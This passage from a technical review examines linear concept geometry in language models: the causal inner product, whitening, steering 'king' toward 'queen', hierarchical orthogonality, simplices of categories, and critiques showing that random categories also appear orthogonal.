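Measuring thousands of concepts one at a time to find M is impractical, so Park and colleagues instead make an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary, with every token equally likely. Under this assumption, learning that a word is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They apply the assumption only to the vocabulary because in running text, French and male words might well occur together for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

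To make the assumption precise, take d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the space. Scale each direction to length 1 under M, and let G be the matrix with these directions as its columns. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. The directions are orthogonal and have length 1, so GᵀMG = I. Hence M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The steering vectors are the columns of MG, which equals G⁻ᵀ. The dot product of a steering vector with a token's γ is that token's reading on the concept.
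3. The readings on different concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, so their covariance matrix (MG)ᵀΣ(MG) is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹.
4. Substituting G⁻ᵀ for MG gives G⁻¹ΣG⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, and therefore Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

If D is the identity matrix, the last line becomes Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹. The causal inner product is then M = Σ⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, and anyone with the model's weights can compute it.

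### The free matrix D

The derivation requires D to be diagonal with positive entries but does not determine their values. Making d concepts orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on the d(d + 1)/2 independent entries of M, which leaves d degrees of freedom, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues set every entry of D to 1 and state that they have no principled reason to prefer this choice.

Each entry of D⁻¹ is the variance of the readings on one concept. If every entry is set to 1, the unit of length for each concept becomes one standard deviation of its readings across the vocabulary, whether the concept divides half of the vocabulary or only a few dozen words.

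This choice does not affect the angles between the d concepts themselves, which are orthogonal for every D. It does affect the angle between any two directions that have a concept in common. In the original four-token vocabulary, the step from "man" to "woman" is (0, −2) and the step from "man" to "queen" is (2, −2). Both change gender, so they are not separable. Three inner products that all keep gender and royalty at right angles disagree about the angle between these two steps:

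| Weight on royalty | Weight on gender | Angle between gender and royalty | Angle between man→woman and man→queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90° | 45° |
| 1 | 9 | 90° | 18° |
| 9 | 1 | 90° | 72° |

A measured angle of, say, 60 degrees between English⇒French and English⇒German would have the same weakness. Both concepts start from English, so a different D could change the angle between them while keeping separable concepts orthogonal. The choice of D therefore also affects claims about the shape formed by several values of one concept, such as a regular simplex.

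### The 60-degree example after whitening

The model with two concepts at 60 degrees shows what whitening does to an angle. Its internal vectors were h = s1·a + s2·b, where s1 and s2 are labels equal to +1 or −1. Suppose each label is +1 half of the time, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If V is the matrix with columns a and b, and R is the matrix with rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1), the covariance of h is VRVᵀ. Then

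VᵀCov(h)⁻¹V = Vᵀ(VRVᵀ)⁻¹V = R⁻¹.

V has cancelled, so the 60-degree angle doesn't affect the result. After whitening, a and b each have squared length 1/(1 − ρ²), given by the diagonal entries of R⁻¹. Their inner product is the off-diagonal entry, −ρ/(1 − ρ²). Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives a cosine of −ρ.

| Share of texts in which s1 and s2 agree | ρ | Cosine between a and b | Angle |
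|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 60° |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 9/10 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 143° |

The results would be the same if a and b had started 10 degrees apart. In this toy case, the angle after whitening depends on how the labels occur together in the researcher's data, not on how the model arranged the two concepts.

The minus sign appears because whitening subtracts from each concept's reading the part that the other concept predicts. With ρ = 0.5, the reading for a is proportional to s1 − 0.5·s2 and the reading for b to s2 − 0.5·s1. The two readings have a correlation of −0.5.

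A language model differs from the toy case in two ways. The covariance comes from the vocabulary, with each token counted once, so the relevant correlations are between properties of tokens and not of texts. There are also thousands of dimensions instead of two, and the researcher has to estimate each direction from a few word pairs. But a similar identity still holds. With M = Σ⁻¹, the steering vectors are Σ⁻¹g1 and Σ⁻¹g2, and the covariance of their readings over the vocabulary is

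g1ᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹g2 = g1ᵀΣ⁻¹g2,

which is the causal inner product of g1 and g2. When both directions have length 1, it is also the correlation between the readings. Measuring whether two concepts are orthogonal under the estimated inner product therefore amounts to measuring whether their readings are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the estimate on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most of their 27 concepts came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has word pairs for verb forms, plurals, comparatives and similar relations. They added four language pairs and a concept that contrasts common words with rare ones, such as "bad" and "terrible". Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, with 11 for male⇒female.

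The experiments could only use words that are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector. A token can also be part of unrelated words. For example, the French words "bas" and "est" are pieces of "basalt" and "estuary", which adds noise to the French directions.

The theory applies only to concepts that have a direction. The earlier comparison with 100,000 random word pairs showed a direction for every concept except thing⇒part, which has pairs such as "bus" and "seats", so the rest of the theory does not apply to that relation. The comparison tested each pair against the average of the other pairs only. Leaving the tested pair out is essential when there are so few pairs, because even if 11 differences were unrelated and mutually orthogonal, each would have a cosine of 0.30 with an average that included it. With four pairs, the cosine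 would be 0.5.

To test orthogonality, they computed the causal inner product of all 351 pairs of concepts and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most were close to zero. The larger values formed blocks, one of ten verb concepts and another of the four language pairs.

These blocks are compatible with the theory, because the concepts in them are mostly not separable, but shared words would also produce them. Two of the verb concepts run from the base form to the "-s" form and from the base form to the "-ing" form, so both subtract the vector of the base form. For any three orthogonal vectors x, y and z of equal length, the cosine between y − x and z − x is 0.5. The blocks therefore do not show that the model has organised verbs in any particular way.

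The concept lower⇒upper had a clearly nonzero inner product with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, although a word's capitalisation and its language can vary separately. Park and colleagues suggest that this reflects spelling rules, which are similar in French and Spanish, while German capitalises all nouns and English only proper nouns. If so, capital letters and language are correlated in the vocabulary, which violates the assumption behind the estimate. The angle would then reflect spelling rules, much as the angle in the toy case reflected the labels.

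They also checked the assumption directly. For all 32,000 tokens, they plotted the readings on male⇒female against those on English⇒French and found no correlation, while the readings on two related verb concepts were correlated. But this plot shows the same number as the corresponding square of the heatmap, because of the identity above.

The heatmap did not include a comparison to random directions. Lee and colleagues note that later work weakened the result by finding that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 28 language pairs in *When Language Representations Interact* and give the same caution about whitening in high dimensions.

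Park and colleagues did compare their estimate with the ordinary dot product, and in LLaMA-2 the difference was smaller than they expected. Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under both. They suggest that the way the model was initialised or trained may have left the unembedding vectors spread about equally in all directions, in which case whitening would change little. The two did disagree on some concepts:

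- Common against rare words had large ordinary dot products with many separable concepts, and the causal inner product made these much smaller.
- English⇒French had small ordinary dot products with the other language pairs. Its causal inner products with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish were large, as the shared language would suggest, while its product with German⇒Spanish stayed near zero.

The two inner products differed much more in Gemma 2B. The ordinary dot product showed no sensible pattern, while the causal inner product gave a heatmap like the one for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for reading tokens as for predicting them, which could give the origin a meaning. This cannot be the full explanation, because a concept direction is a difference between two vectors, so moving the origin does not change it. The Gemma result is good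 evidence that ordinary cosines between concepts can be misleading. It is weaker evidence for the causal inner product, because Σ⁻¹ is only one of many alternatives to the dot product.

### Turning "king" into "queen"

The steering test used the four words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", which differ in gender and capitalisation. ChatGPT-4 wrote texts that should continue with "king", and Park and colleagues kept the 15 for which LLaMA-2 ranked that word first. They then took the direction g of each concept in turn and added Σ⁻¹g, multiplied by a strength between 0 and 0.4, to the hidden state.

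Steering with male⇒female raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" and barely changed those of "King" against "king". Steering with capitalisation raised the second and barely changed the first, while French⇒Spanish changed neither. The theory predicts all three results.

The 15 texts do not amount to 15 separate tests, however. By the softmax formula, steering with strength t changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by

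t(γ(queen) − γ(king))ᵀΣ⁻¹g.

The hidden state does not appear in this expression, so the change is the same for every text. This change is again a causal inner product between a word pair and a concept direction, and the experiment confirms that the pair aligns with the gender direction but not with the capitalisation or language directions.

The words that become most likely depend on the text, and some results were less clean than the one for "Long live the". For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" ranked first and "queen" second at the largest strength, followed by "female", "her" and "member". The prediction had shifted towards women in general and partly away from monarchs.

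*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying problem. Keeping certain log odds constant does not keep the probabilities constant, because other words can gain or lose probability. Suppose we add "friend", with the vector (1, −3), to the original four-token vocabulary. Its probability is 3% at the hidden state (1, 0.5). Adding (0, −1) to that state swaps the odds of "king" and "queen" and leaves the odds of "king" against "man" unchanged, as intended, but it also raises the probability of "friend" to 39%.

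### Training without whitening

Whether whitening helps in practice is a separate question from whether it makes concepts orthogonal. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2 2B. It learns 2,048 general features, each with 32 more specific ones below it. Before training, they discarded rare and meaningless tokens, which left 186,032 of about 256,000, and whitened the vectors.

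With whitening, the features that responded to "Queen" included one for kings, one for women and ladies, and one for tokens that begin with "qu". The researchers could find no coherent meaning in the features without whitening. They judged this by reading examples selected to show a variety of features, and they report no measurements.

The failure without whitening may have a simple explanation that does not involve separable concepts. An autoencoder learns by minimising the squared distance between each vector and its reconstruction, and reproducing the directions in which the vectors vary most reduces this error most. If these directions have little to do with meaning, the autoencoder will learn meaningless features. Whitening removes this bias by giving every direction the same variance. Muchane and colleagues still found interpretable features in their main experiments, where they only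 rescaled vectors from the model's 20th layer to length 1, without whitening them. For example, they found a feature for airports and a more specific one for airports in the United States.

A stricter control would stretch the space by the same amounts as whitening does, but along random directions. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) ran that control on a different task, transferring concept vectors from one language to another, and found that the true directions had no advantage over random ones. The autoencoder still lacks this comparison.

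### A geometry that changes with the context

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* revises the earlier account more deeply, by replacing the single inner product with one that depends on the text. It starts from the requirement that two hidden states should be close when they lead to similar predictions. The usual measure of the difference between two predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small change δ in the hidden state, the divergence between the old and the new prediction is approximately

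½ δᵀCov[γ | λ]δ.

Here Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The causal inner product uses the same formula but weights all tokens equally. The two coincide at the hidden state λ = 0, where every score is zero and all tokens are equally likely, but no useful text would produce this uniform prediction.

The angles can change with how heavily each token is weighted. In the vocabulary with only "king", "man" and "woman", whitening made the steps from "man" to "king" and from "man" to "woman" meet at 60 degrees. If a text makes "man" 90% likely and the other two 5% each, the angle under the inverse of the new covariance is 87 degrees. If it makes "man" 5% likely and the others 47.5% each, the angle is 25 degrees. With "queen" restored, gender and royalty are orthogonal in every context, because each word's score is the sum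 of a gender part and a royalty part, which makes the two vary independently under any prediction. Adding one more word, such as "friend", is enough to disturb this orthogonality.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, measured how much the weighting of tokens matters in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. One measure is the total squared change in the scores over the whole vocabulary, which equals the number of tokens times δᵀΣδ, the squared length of δ under the causal inner product carried over to hidden states. The other is the change in the prediction itself.

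Xu altered hidden states along the 5% of directions that affect the scores least. These alterations moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much. This is because the most plausible next words often differ along these directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole varies little there. If a text is equally likely to continue with "cup" or "glass", a small shift between the two changes the prediction far more than the same shift between two words that would never occur. The effect was uneven, with a tenth of the documents accounting for most of the excess loss. Xu's experiment concerns lengths, not the angles between concepts, but it shows that treating all tokens equally can misjudge how much a change in the hidden state affects the prediction.

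The revised theory also changes how to steer. Besides the hidden state λ, each prediction has a second set of coordinates, φ(λ), which is the average of the unembedding vectors weighted by the predicted probabilities. A straight path in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other, and the two straight paths blend predictions differently. Suppose the probabilities for one caption are 0.899 for a picture of a black dog, 0.001 for a white dog and 0.1 for a black-and-white dog, and a second caption reverses the first two. Halfway between their hidden states, the black-and-white dog has a probability of 0.62, since it is the only picture that fits both captions reasonably well. Halfway between their average vectors, its probability is still 0.1. Park, Nief and colleagues conclude that no flat geometry can capture both ways of blending, because it has only one kind of straight line.

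They argue that a probe's weights β belong with the average vectors, so steering should add β to φ(λ) and not to λ. For a small step of size ε, the required change in the hidden state is

Δλ = ε Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹β.

This has the same form as the earlier steering vector Σ⁻¹g, but uses the covariance for the current text and recomputes it after every step. The method, called dual steering, finds the hidden state whose prediction diverges least from the original among all those that give the probe a chosen reading. If the prediction splits cleanly into the target concept and everything else, dual steering changes everything else as little as possible.

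In practice, the weighted covariance matrix often has no inverse. When a text leaves only "father" and "uncle" as likely words, the matrix contains no variation between male and female, so it cannot be inverted. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. This makes the matrix invertible, but it brings back some dependence on the coordinates, because the identity matrix represents the ordinary dot product.

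They tested dual steering on Gemma 3 4B with verb forms and English⇒French, and on MetaCLIP 2, a model that matches images to captions. Dual steering preserved the probabilities of unrelated outputs better than adding the probe's weights directly to the hidden state. In one example, the text ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the goal was to change the next word from "maintain" to "maintains". Partway through the change, direct addition gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it from one verb form to the other. The experiments did not include the earlier vector Σ⁻¹g. They support using some inner product other than the ordinary one, but do not measure how much letting it vary with the text helps.

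The inner product that varies with the text has a justification that the matrix D lacks. It comes from the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures the lengths of small changes in a probability distribution and the angles between them. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) justifies this metric with a theorem by Chentsov. Up to an overall scale, it is the only metric that never changes when an outcome is split in fixed proportions, such as "king" into "king" and "King", which adds no information about anything else. This leaves one free number instead of 4,096, and it doesn't affect angles. But the theorem doesn't involve concepts, so it doesn't guarantee that separable concepts are orthogonal.

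## Orthogonal hierarchies and simplices of categories

The causal inner product applied to concepts with counterfactual word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". Most categories have no such pairs, since no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. In their 2024 paper, Park and colleagues extend the account to categories by defining the vector for "animal" by its effect on the model's predictions. They derive the laws about hierarchies and simplices from that definition.

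They work in whitened coordinates, where g(y) is the whitened unembedding vector of a token y and ℓ is the hidden state, transformed so that the token's score is still ℓ·g(y). The ordinary dot product in these coordinates is the estimated causal inner product.

### Raising every animal equally

The 2023 definition required that adding a concept's vector to the hidden state leave every separable concept unchanged. Mammal⇒bird isn't separable from "animal", because a word can't refer to a mammal or a bird without referring to an animal, so the definition allows the vector for "animal" to change it. But if adding that vector also made mammals more likely relative to birds, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

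The new definition rules this out. Each attribute has a set of tokens, and one attribute is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's. A contrast is subordinate to "animal" if both sides are animals, as in dog⇒cat, or if both are non-animals. Adding the vector for "animal" must raise the probability of an animal word while leaving every separable or subordinate concept unchanged.

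Let u be a vector of length 1 that meets this requirement. Adding a multiple t of u to the hidden state changes the log odds of "dog" against "owl" by

t u·(g(dog) − g(owl)).

This must be zero, so u·g(dog) = u·g(owl). The proof treats every pair of single words as a concept, so the same holds for any two animal words and for any two non-animal words, such as "car" and "flower". All animal words therefore have the same dot product with u, and all other words share a smaller one.

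Since the origin of the unembedding space is arbitrary, we can choose one that makes the value for non-animals zero. To find one origin that does this for every category, we need as many linearly independent category vectors as the space has dimensions. In practice, Park and colleagues subtract the average of all the unembedding vectors. A random word is usually not an animal, a tool or a disease, so its dot product with the vector for any of those categories should be near zero.

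### From a direction to a vector

So far "animal" has only a direction, and directions can't be subtracted meaningfully. Doubling the length of "animal" would turn the difference "mammal" minus "animal" to point somewhere else. The constant dot product supplies a natural length. If u·g(y) = 3 for every animal word, Park and colleagues give the vector for "animal" the length 3. Calling that vector a, we get

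a·g(y) = |a|² for every animal word, and a·g(y) = 0 for every other word.

All the animal words lie in one hyperplane perpendicular to the vector a, and a is the point of that hyperplane closest to the origin.

This condition is demanding because it makes "cat" exactly as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues expect trained vectors to meet it only approximately, with the dot products of animal words scattered around |a|² and a spread that is small compared with the gap to the non-animals.

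### Four right angles

Let m, b, p and d be the vectors for "mammal", "bird", "plant" and "dog". Hierarchical orthogonality has four forms:

1. a is orthogonal to m − a.
2. a is orthogonal to b − m.
3. a − p is orthogonal to b − m.
4. m − a is orthogonal to d − m.

The first form is the most important. The vector m − a has a dot product of |m|² − |a|² with mammal words, −|a|² with other animal words and zero with all other words. Adding it to the hidden state therefore shifts probability from other animals to mammals, so it is the steering vector for that contrast within "animal". By definition, adding a must leave this contrast unchanged. Under the causal inner product, a concept's steering vector and its readout point the same way, so a must be orthogonal to m − a.

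The others follow quickly. Applying the first form to mammals and to birds gives a·m = |a|² and a·b = |a|², and subtracting one from the other gives the second. For the third, mammals and birds are both non-plants, so p must also be orthogonal to b − m. The fourth comes from multiplying out:

(m − a)·(d − m) = m·d − m·m − a·d + a·m = |m|² − |m|² − |a|² + |a|² = 0.

The first form requires more of the inner product than the 2023 definition does. That definition made separable concepts orthogonal, but "animal" and "mammal rather than some other animal" are not separable. The length condition alone doesn't guarantee orthogonality either. Suppose all non-animals are at (0, 0), all mammals at (1, 2) and all birds at (1, −1). The vector a = (1, 0) has a dot product of 1, equal to |a|², with every animal and 0 with everything else. The vector m = (1.5, 1.5) has a dot product of 4.5, equal to |m|²,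 with every mammal and 0 with everything else. Both vectors meet the length condition exactly, yet the angle between a and m − a is about 72 degrees rather than 90.

Whitening changes this. Suppose the vocabulary has equally many mammals and birds and a far larger number of non-animals. Up to rotation and scale, whitening moves the mammals and birds almost exactly to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The vector for "mammal" becomes (1, 1) and the vector for "animal" is still (1, 0), so their difference, (0, 1), is at right angles to the "animal" vector. The result would be the same for almost any starting positions of the mammals and birds, so in this idealised case the right angle comes from whitening and from counting every mammal as an animal, not from how the model arranges the two groups. The same thing happened to the two concepts at 60 degrees.

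The first form also implies that vectors grow longer further down the hierarchy. Since m is the sum of a and a step perpendicular to a, Pythagoras' theorem gives |m|² = |a|² + |m − a|². If "animal" has length 3 and the step to "mammal" has length 4, "mammal" has length 5, and the cosine between "animal" and "mammal" is 0.6. The step from "mammal" to "dog" is perpendicular to both "animal" and the step to "mammal", so the squared length of "dog" is that of "mammal" plus that of the new step. Earlier researchers often placed hierarchies in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows very fast with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. Park and colleagues found no such curvature in the models they studied.

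### What the simplex theorem claims

Park and colleagues represent a category as a polytope, a solid shape whose corners come from the vectors for the category's values. The polytope for {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} has corners that come from four vectors. Any list of concepts has a polytope, even an unnatural list such as their example {dog, sandwich, running}.

The simplex theorem also assumes that, for every probability distribution over k mutually exclusive values, some hidden state of the model produces that distribution. Under this assumption, the k vectors form a simplex with k corners, which spans k − 1 dimensions.

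The reason is easiest to see when each value is a single word. To produce probabilities Q₁ to Qₖ in the right proportions, the hidden state has to satisfy

ℓ·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₁)) = log(Qᵢ / Q₁) for i = 2 to k.

These are k − 1 linear equations. They have a solution for every choice of positive probabilities exactly when the k − 1 differences are linearly independent, which is the definition of a simplex. (Softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, so distributions containing zeros don't count.)

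If "mammal", "bird" and "fish" are instead evenly spaced on a line, in that order, their scores are also evenly spaced. Whenever "mammal" and "fish" are equally likely, "bird" is then just as likely, so no hidden state could give "mammal" and "fish" 45% each and "bird" 10%.

Park and colleagues make a geometric argument for categories with many words. If three vectors form a triangle, moving the hidden state perpendicular to one side, toward the opposite corner, raises the probability of that corner's value without changing the ratio of the other two probabilities. If the vectors lie on a line, no movement along that line does this. The argument extends to more values by adding one corner at a time.

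The theorem doesn't imply that the corners are equally far apart. A model could place "mammal" close to "bird" and far from "fish", and the three would still form a simplex. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (5, 5) form one, although their distances range from 1 to about 7. So do (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0.001), although they almost lie on a line. Showing that a simplex is regular would require a further argument about lengths.

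A simplex remains a simplex after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so the simplex law is the only one of the geometric laws that doesn't depend on the inner product. It is also the easiest to satisfy. Gemma 2B's space has 2,048 dimensions, so up to 2,049 points scattered at random will almost always form a simplex. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same shapes for random categories. The theorem's condition doesn't single out natural categories either, because a model may well be able to distribute probability freely over "dog", "sandwich" and "running".

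Together, the two results imply, through the second form of orthogonality, that the whole simplex of mammals, birds, reptiles and fish is perpendicular to "animal". The simplex of dogs, tigers and elephants has its own set of directions, perpendicular to "mammal". Park and colleagues summarise a hierarchy as a direct sum of simplices, which means that each branching of the tree has its own simplex and the simplices lie in mutually perpendicular spaces.

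### Estimating the vectors

Park and colleagues test 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They include only tokens that begin with a space, because Gemma uses those for whole words. If a category has only one subcategory, they merge the two, and if a category has several parents, they use only one.

A good estimate of a category's vector v should give all its words nearly the same dot product, far from that of other words. Linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical method, looks for a direction that separates groups widely while keeping each group tight. The estimator is a variant of it:

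v = (u·ḡ)u, where u is C⁻¹ḡ scaled to length 1.

Here ḡ is the average vector of the category's words, and C is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns ḡ away from directions in which these words differ from each other. Words outside the category affect the estimate only through the centring and whitening.

Suppose a category has two words, at (2, 2) and (4, 1). If we used their average, (3, 1.5), as the category's vector, the words' dot products with it, divided by its squared length, would be 0.8 and 1.2. With v = (1.2, 2.4) instead, both values are exactly 1.

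Fifty vectors can vary in at most 49 directions, so the measured variance is zero in the remaining 1,999 and C has no inverse. Park and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends C with a multiple of the identity matrix. The resulting vectors are similar to plain averages, but the words scatter less around them.

### Do the vectors work on new words?

In the first version of the paper, Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector v to 80% of its words and tested it on the other 20%. They measured v·g(y)/|v|², which in theory is 1 for every member of the category and 0 for everything else. The average over the training words is 1 by construction, so only the held-out words are informative. The held-out average was close to 1 for most categories, while the average for random words was close to 0. When Park and colleagues later shuffled the vectors among the tokens, which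 destroys the link to meaning, the held-out average dropped to about 0.

This is good evidence that the categories are decodable and that their vectors carry over to new words. The test is stricter than an ordinary probe's accuracy, which requires only that members fall on the correct side of a threshold, not that they have equal readings. But it involves one category at a time, so it provides no evidence about the angles between different categories' vectors.

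A second test concerned steering. For each of three pairs of contrasts, Park and colleagues scaled the parent contrast's vector to length 1 and computed how much adding it would change the log odds between words. As in the "king" and "queen" test, this change is the same for every text. The table shows its mean and standard deviation over all pairs of words.

| Added contrast | Change in its own log odds | Contrast within it | Change in the log odds within it |
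|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average effect on the inner contrast is close to zero, as predicted, but the definition requires zero change for every pair of words. A change of one standard deviation multiplies the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by about 3.4, and between a crystal and a food by about 4.7. These effects are much smaller than the intended ones but not negligible. The vectors also came from the full word lists, so this test did not use held-out words.

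To plot "animal", Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 list words for plants and for six familiar kinds of animal, because WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate" and "invertebrate". They checked the lists by hand, then projected the whole vocabulary onto planes such as the one spanned by the vector for "animal" and the vector for "bird" minus the vector for "mammal". Animal words clustered at a roughly constant distance along the "animal" vector, and most other words stayed near zero. Since the plotted animals are the words used to fit the vectors, the fitting also explains some of this tidiness.

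### Cosines across the hierarchy

The first version tested the angles with heatmaps, which show the cosine for every pair of noun categories as a coloured square. One heatmap compared the category vectors, and its pattern closely matched the map of which categories contain which. For example, "mammal" and "animal" had a high cosine. Another compared the steps from parent to child and showed that a step was nearly orthogonal to the one from grandparent to parent, as the fourth form requires. Verbs gave similar results.

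The published version measures orthogonality more directly by plotting the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. The cosine was near zero across the noun hierarchy, but only with whitening, so orthogonality holds under the causal inner product but not under the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues also tested shuffled vectors, which were orthogonal too as long as the child's words were a subset of the parent's.

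Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors. This similarity disappeared after shuffling, so it is better evidence of semantic structure. Park and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that both vectors contain the vector for "animal". But even when the steps from parent to child are orthogonal to the parent, the angle between siblings can vary. For example, if "animal" has length 3 and "mammal" and "bird" each have length 5, the cosine between the siblings is 9/25, or 0.36, when the two steps are perpendicular to each other, and −0.28 when they point in opposite directions.

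The length condition predicts a cosine near zero. It requires every bird word to have a dot product of zero with the vector for "mammal", and the estimated vector for "bird" is close to an average of bird words. A clearly positive cosine therefore means that bird words have, on average, a positive dot product with the vector for "mammal", so adding that vector would make birds somewhat more likely too. The test on random words could easily miss this, since few random words are birds. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* likewise concludes that the hierarchy in the vectors is robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal directions.

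### From the first version to the published one

The first version appeared in June 2024. The revised version, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, changes both the evidence and the claims.

| | First version | ICLR 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B and LLaMA-3 8B |
| Words used for fitting and testing | 80% and 20% | 70% and 30% |
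| Error bars on the projections | 1.96 standard errors of the mean | One standard deviation |
| Comparisons for the angles | None | Shuffled vectors, random parents, ordinary dot product |
| Shape of a category, in the abstract | Simplex | Polytope |
| Simplex result | Theorem in the main text | Proposition in an appendix |
| Statements in the orthogonality theorem | Five | Four |

The new error bars matter because the length condition concerns individual words, and a standard deviation shows how far individual words differ from the average. A standard error shows how precisely the average is known, and it shrinks as a category gains words. The results for LLaMA-3 matched those for Gemma, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

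The move from simplices to polytopes weakens the main claim, since the convex hull of any finite set of vectors is a polytope. The simplex result and its proof did not change in substance. The published version drops the first of the original theorem's five statements, that b − m is a steering vector for mammal⇒bird, and derives it separately. It also relaxes the condition for choosing a common origin. The proof still needs as many attributes as the space has dimensions, but their vectors now only have to be linearly independent, whereas the first version required the attributes to be mutually separable.

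Both versions cover only the final layer and only categories whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the single-token limit excludes even simple relations, such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, because the name takes more than one token.

### Categories as combinations of attributes

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, avoids the restriction to single tokens by averaging the final layer's vectors over all the tokens of a name and over its synonyms. The paper, presented at ICLR 2026, also defines a category as a combination of attributes rather than a list of members, so a bird of prey is whatever has the attributes of a bird and also hunts.

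Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and objects with the attribute should lie on one side of the threshold. A category is the region where several such conditions hold. Combining the conditions of two categories gives their intersection, or meet. The smallest category that contains both is their join. With these operations, the categories form a lattice, a structure in which any two members have a meet and a join.

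Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always produce a lattice. However, the proof requires only a table of which objects have which attributes, so random directions would also produce one. Experiments are needed to test whether the lattice resembles the real hierarchy.

The experiments covered animals, plants, foods, events and cognition in WordNet. The animal set had 7,342 objects and 100 attributes, such as laying eggs. GPT-4o produced the list of attributes and labelled which objects had them. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a direction and threshold recovered these labels with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 78% to 83% for animals, plants and foods, and 70% to 75% for events and cognition. Random directions scored 45% to 50%.

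To infer that one category falls under another, Xiong checked whether the first had high readings on the attributes most prominent in the second. F1 scores ranged from 57% to 77%. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the method beat a simpler one based on averages. The exception was plants in Mistral 7B.

Xiong sampled 200 pairs of categories in each domain and ranked candidate answers for their meets and joins. The method ranked the correct answers higher than random scoring or averaging did, but some of the published examples of meets are not intersections. The ten highest-ranked candidates for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" were "horse", "pony", "stallion" and other words for horses, none of which applies to zebras.

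None of these experiments measured the angle between a parent and the step to its child, or compared the distances between siblings. The theory requires at most that attribute directions be linearly independent, and some, such as those for eating grasses and eating plants, were visibly close together. Xiong's results therefore add to the evidence that attributes are decodable and that their readings can be combined to recover part of a hierarchy, but they don't test either geometric law.

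## Why invented categories pass the same tests

If right angles and simplices reflect how a language model organises meaning, categories that mean nothing shouldn't have them. Golechha and Nandi (2024) tested this in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* by running Park and colleagues' code on two new lists of words. One list had emotion words grouped into joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other had five nonsense categories, each with around 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

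In the plots, the nonsense categories showed much the same right angles and simplex as the animal categories. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an expanded version that became an ICLR blog post in 2025, added a test with an untrained unembedding matrix. The animal categories still produced right angles and a simplex, even though the matrix's random numbers contain no information about animals. The post concludes that the published results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

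The plots show only a resemblance. The critique's mathematical argument is stronger because it predicts how close to 90 degrees the angles should be when the categories have no meaning.

### Right angles by default

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.022, and 95% of random pairs lie within about 2.5 degrees of a right angle. A heatmap of 593 unrelated categories would contain 175,528 pairs, and only about one would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

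Trained word vectors aren't random, but whitening makes them resemble random vectors in this respect. After whitening, the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ over all N tokens is the identity matrix I, and so

(1/N²) Σ (g(y)·g(z))² = trace(I²) = d,

where the sum runs over every pair of tokens. The average squared length is also d. If the tokens have similar lengths, a typical squared cosine is therefore about d/d² = 1/d, the same as for random directions. This holds for a trained matrix and an untrained one alike, so the fact that most words are nearly orthogonal after whitening provides no evidence about training. Particular pairs can still have large cosines, and those may be informative.

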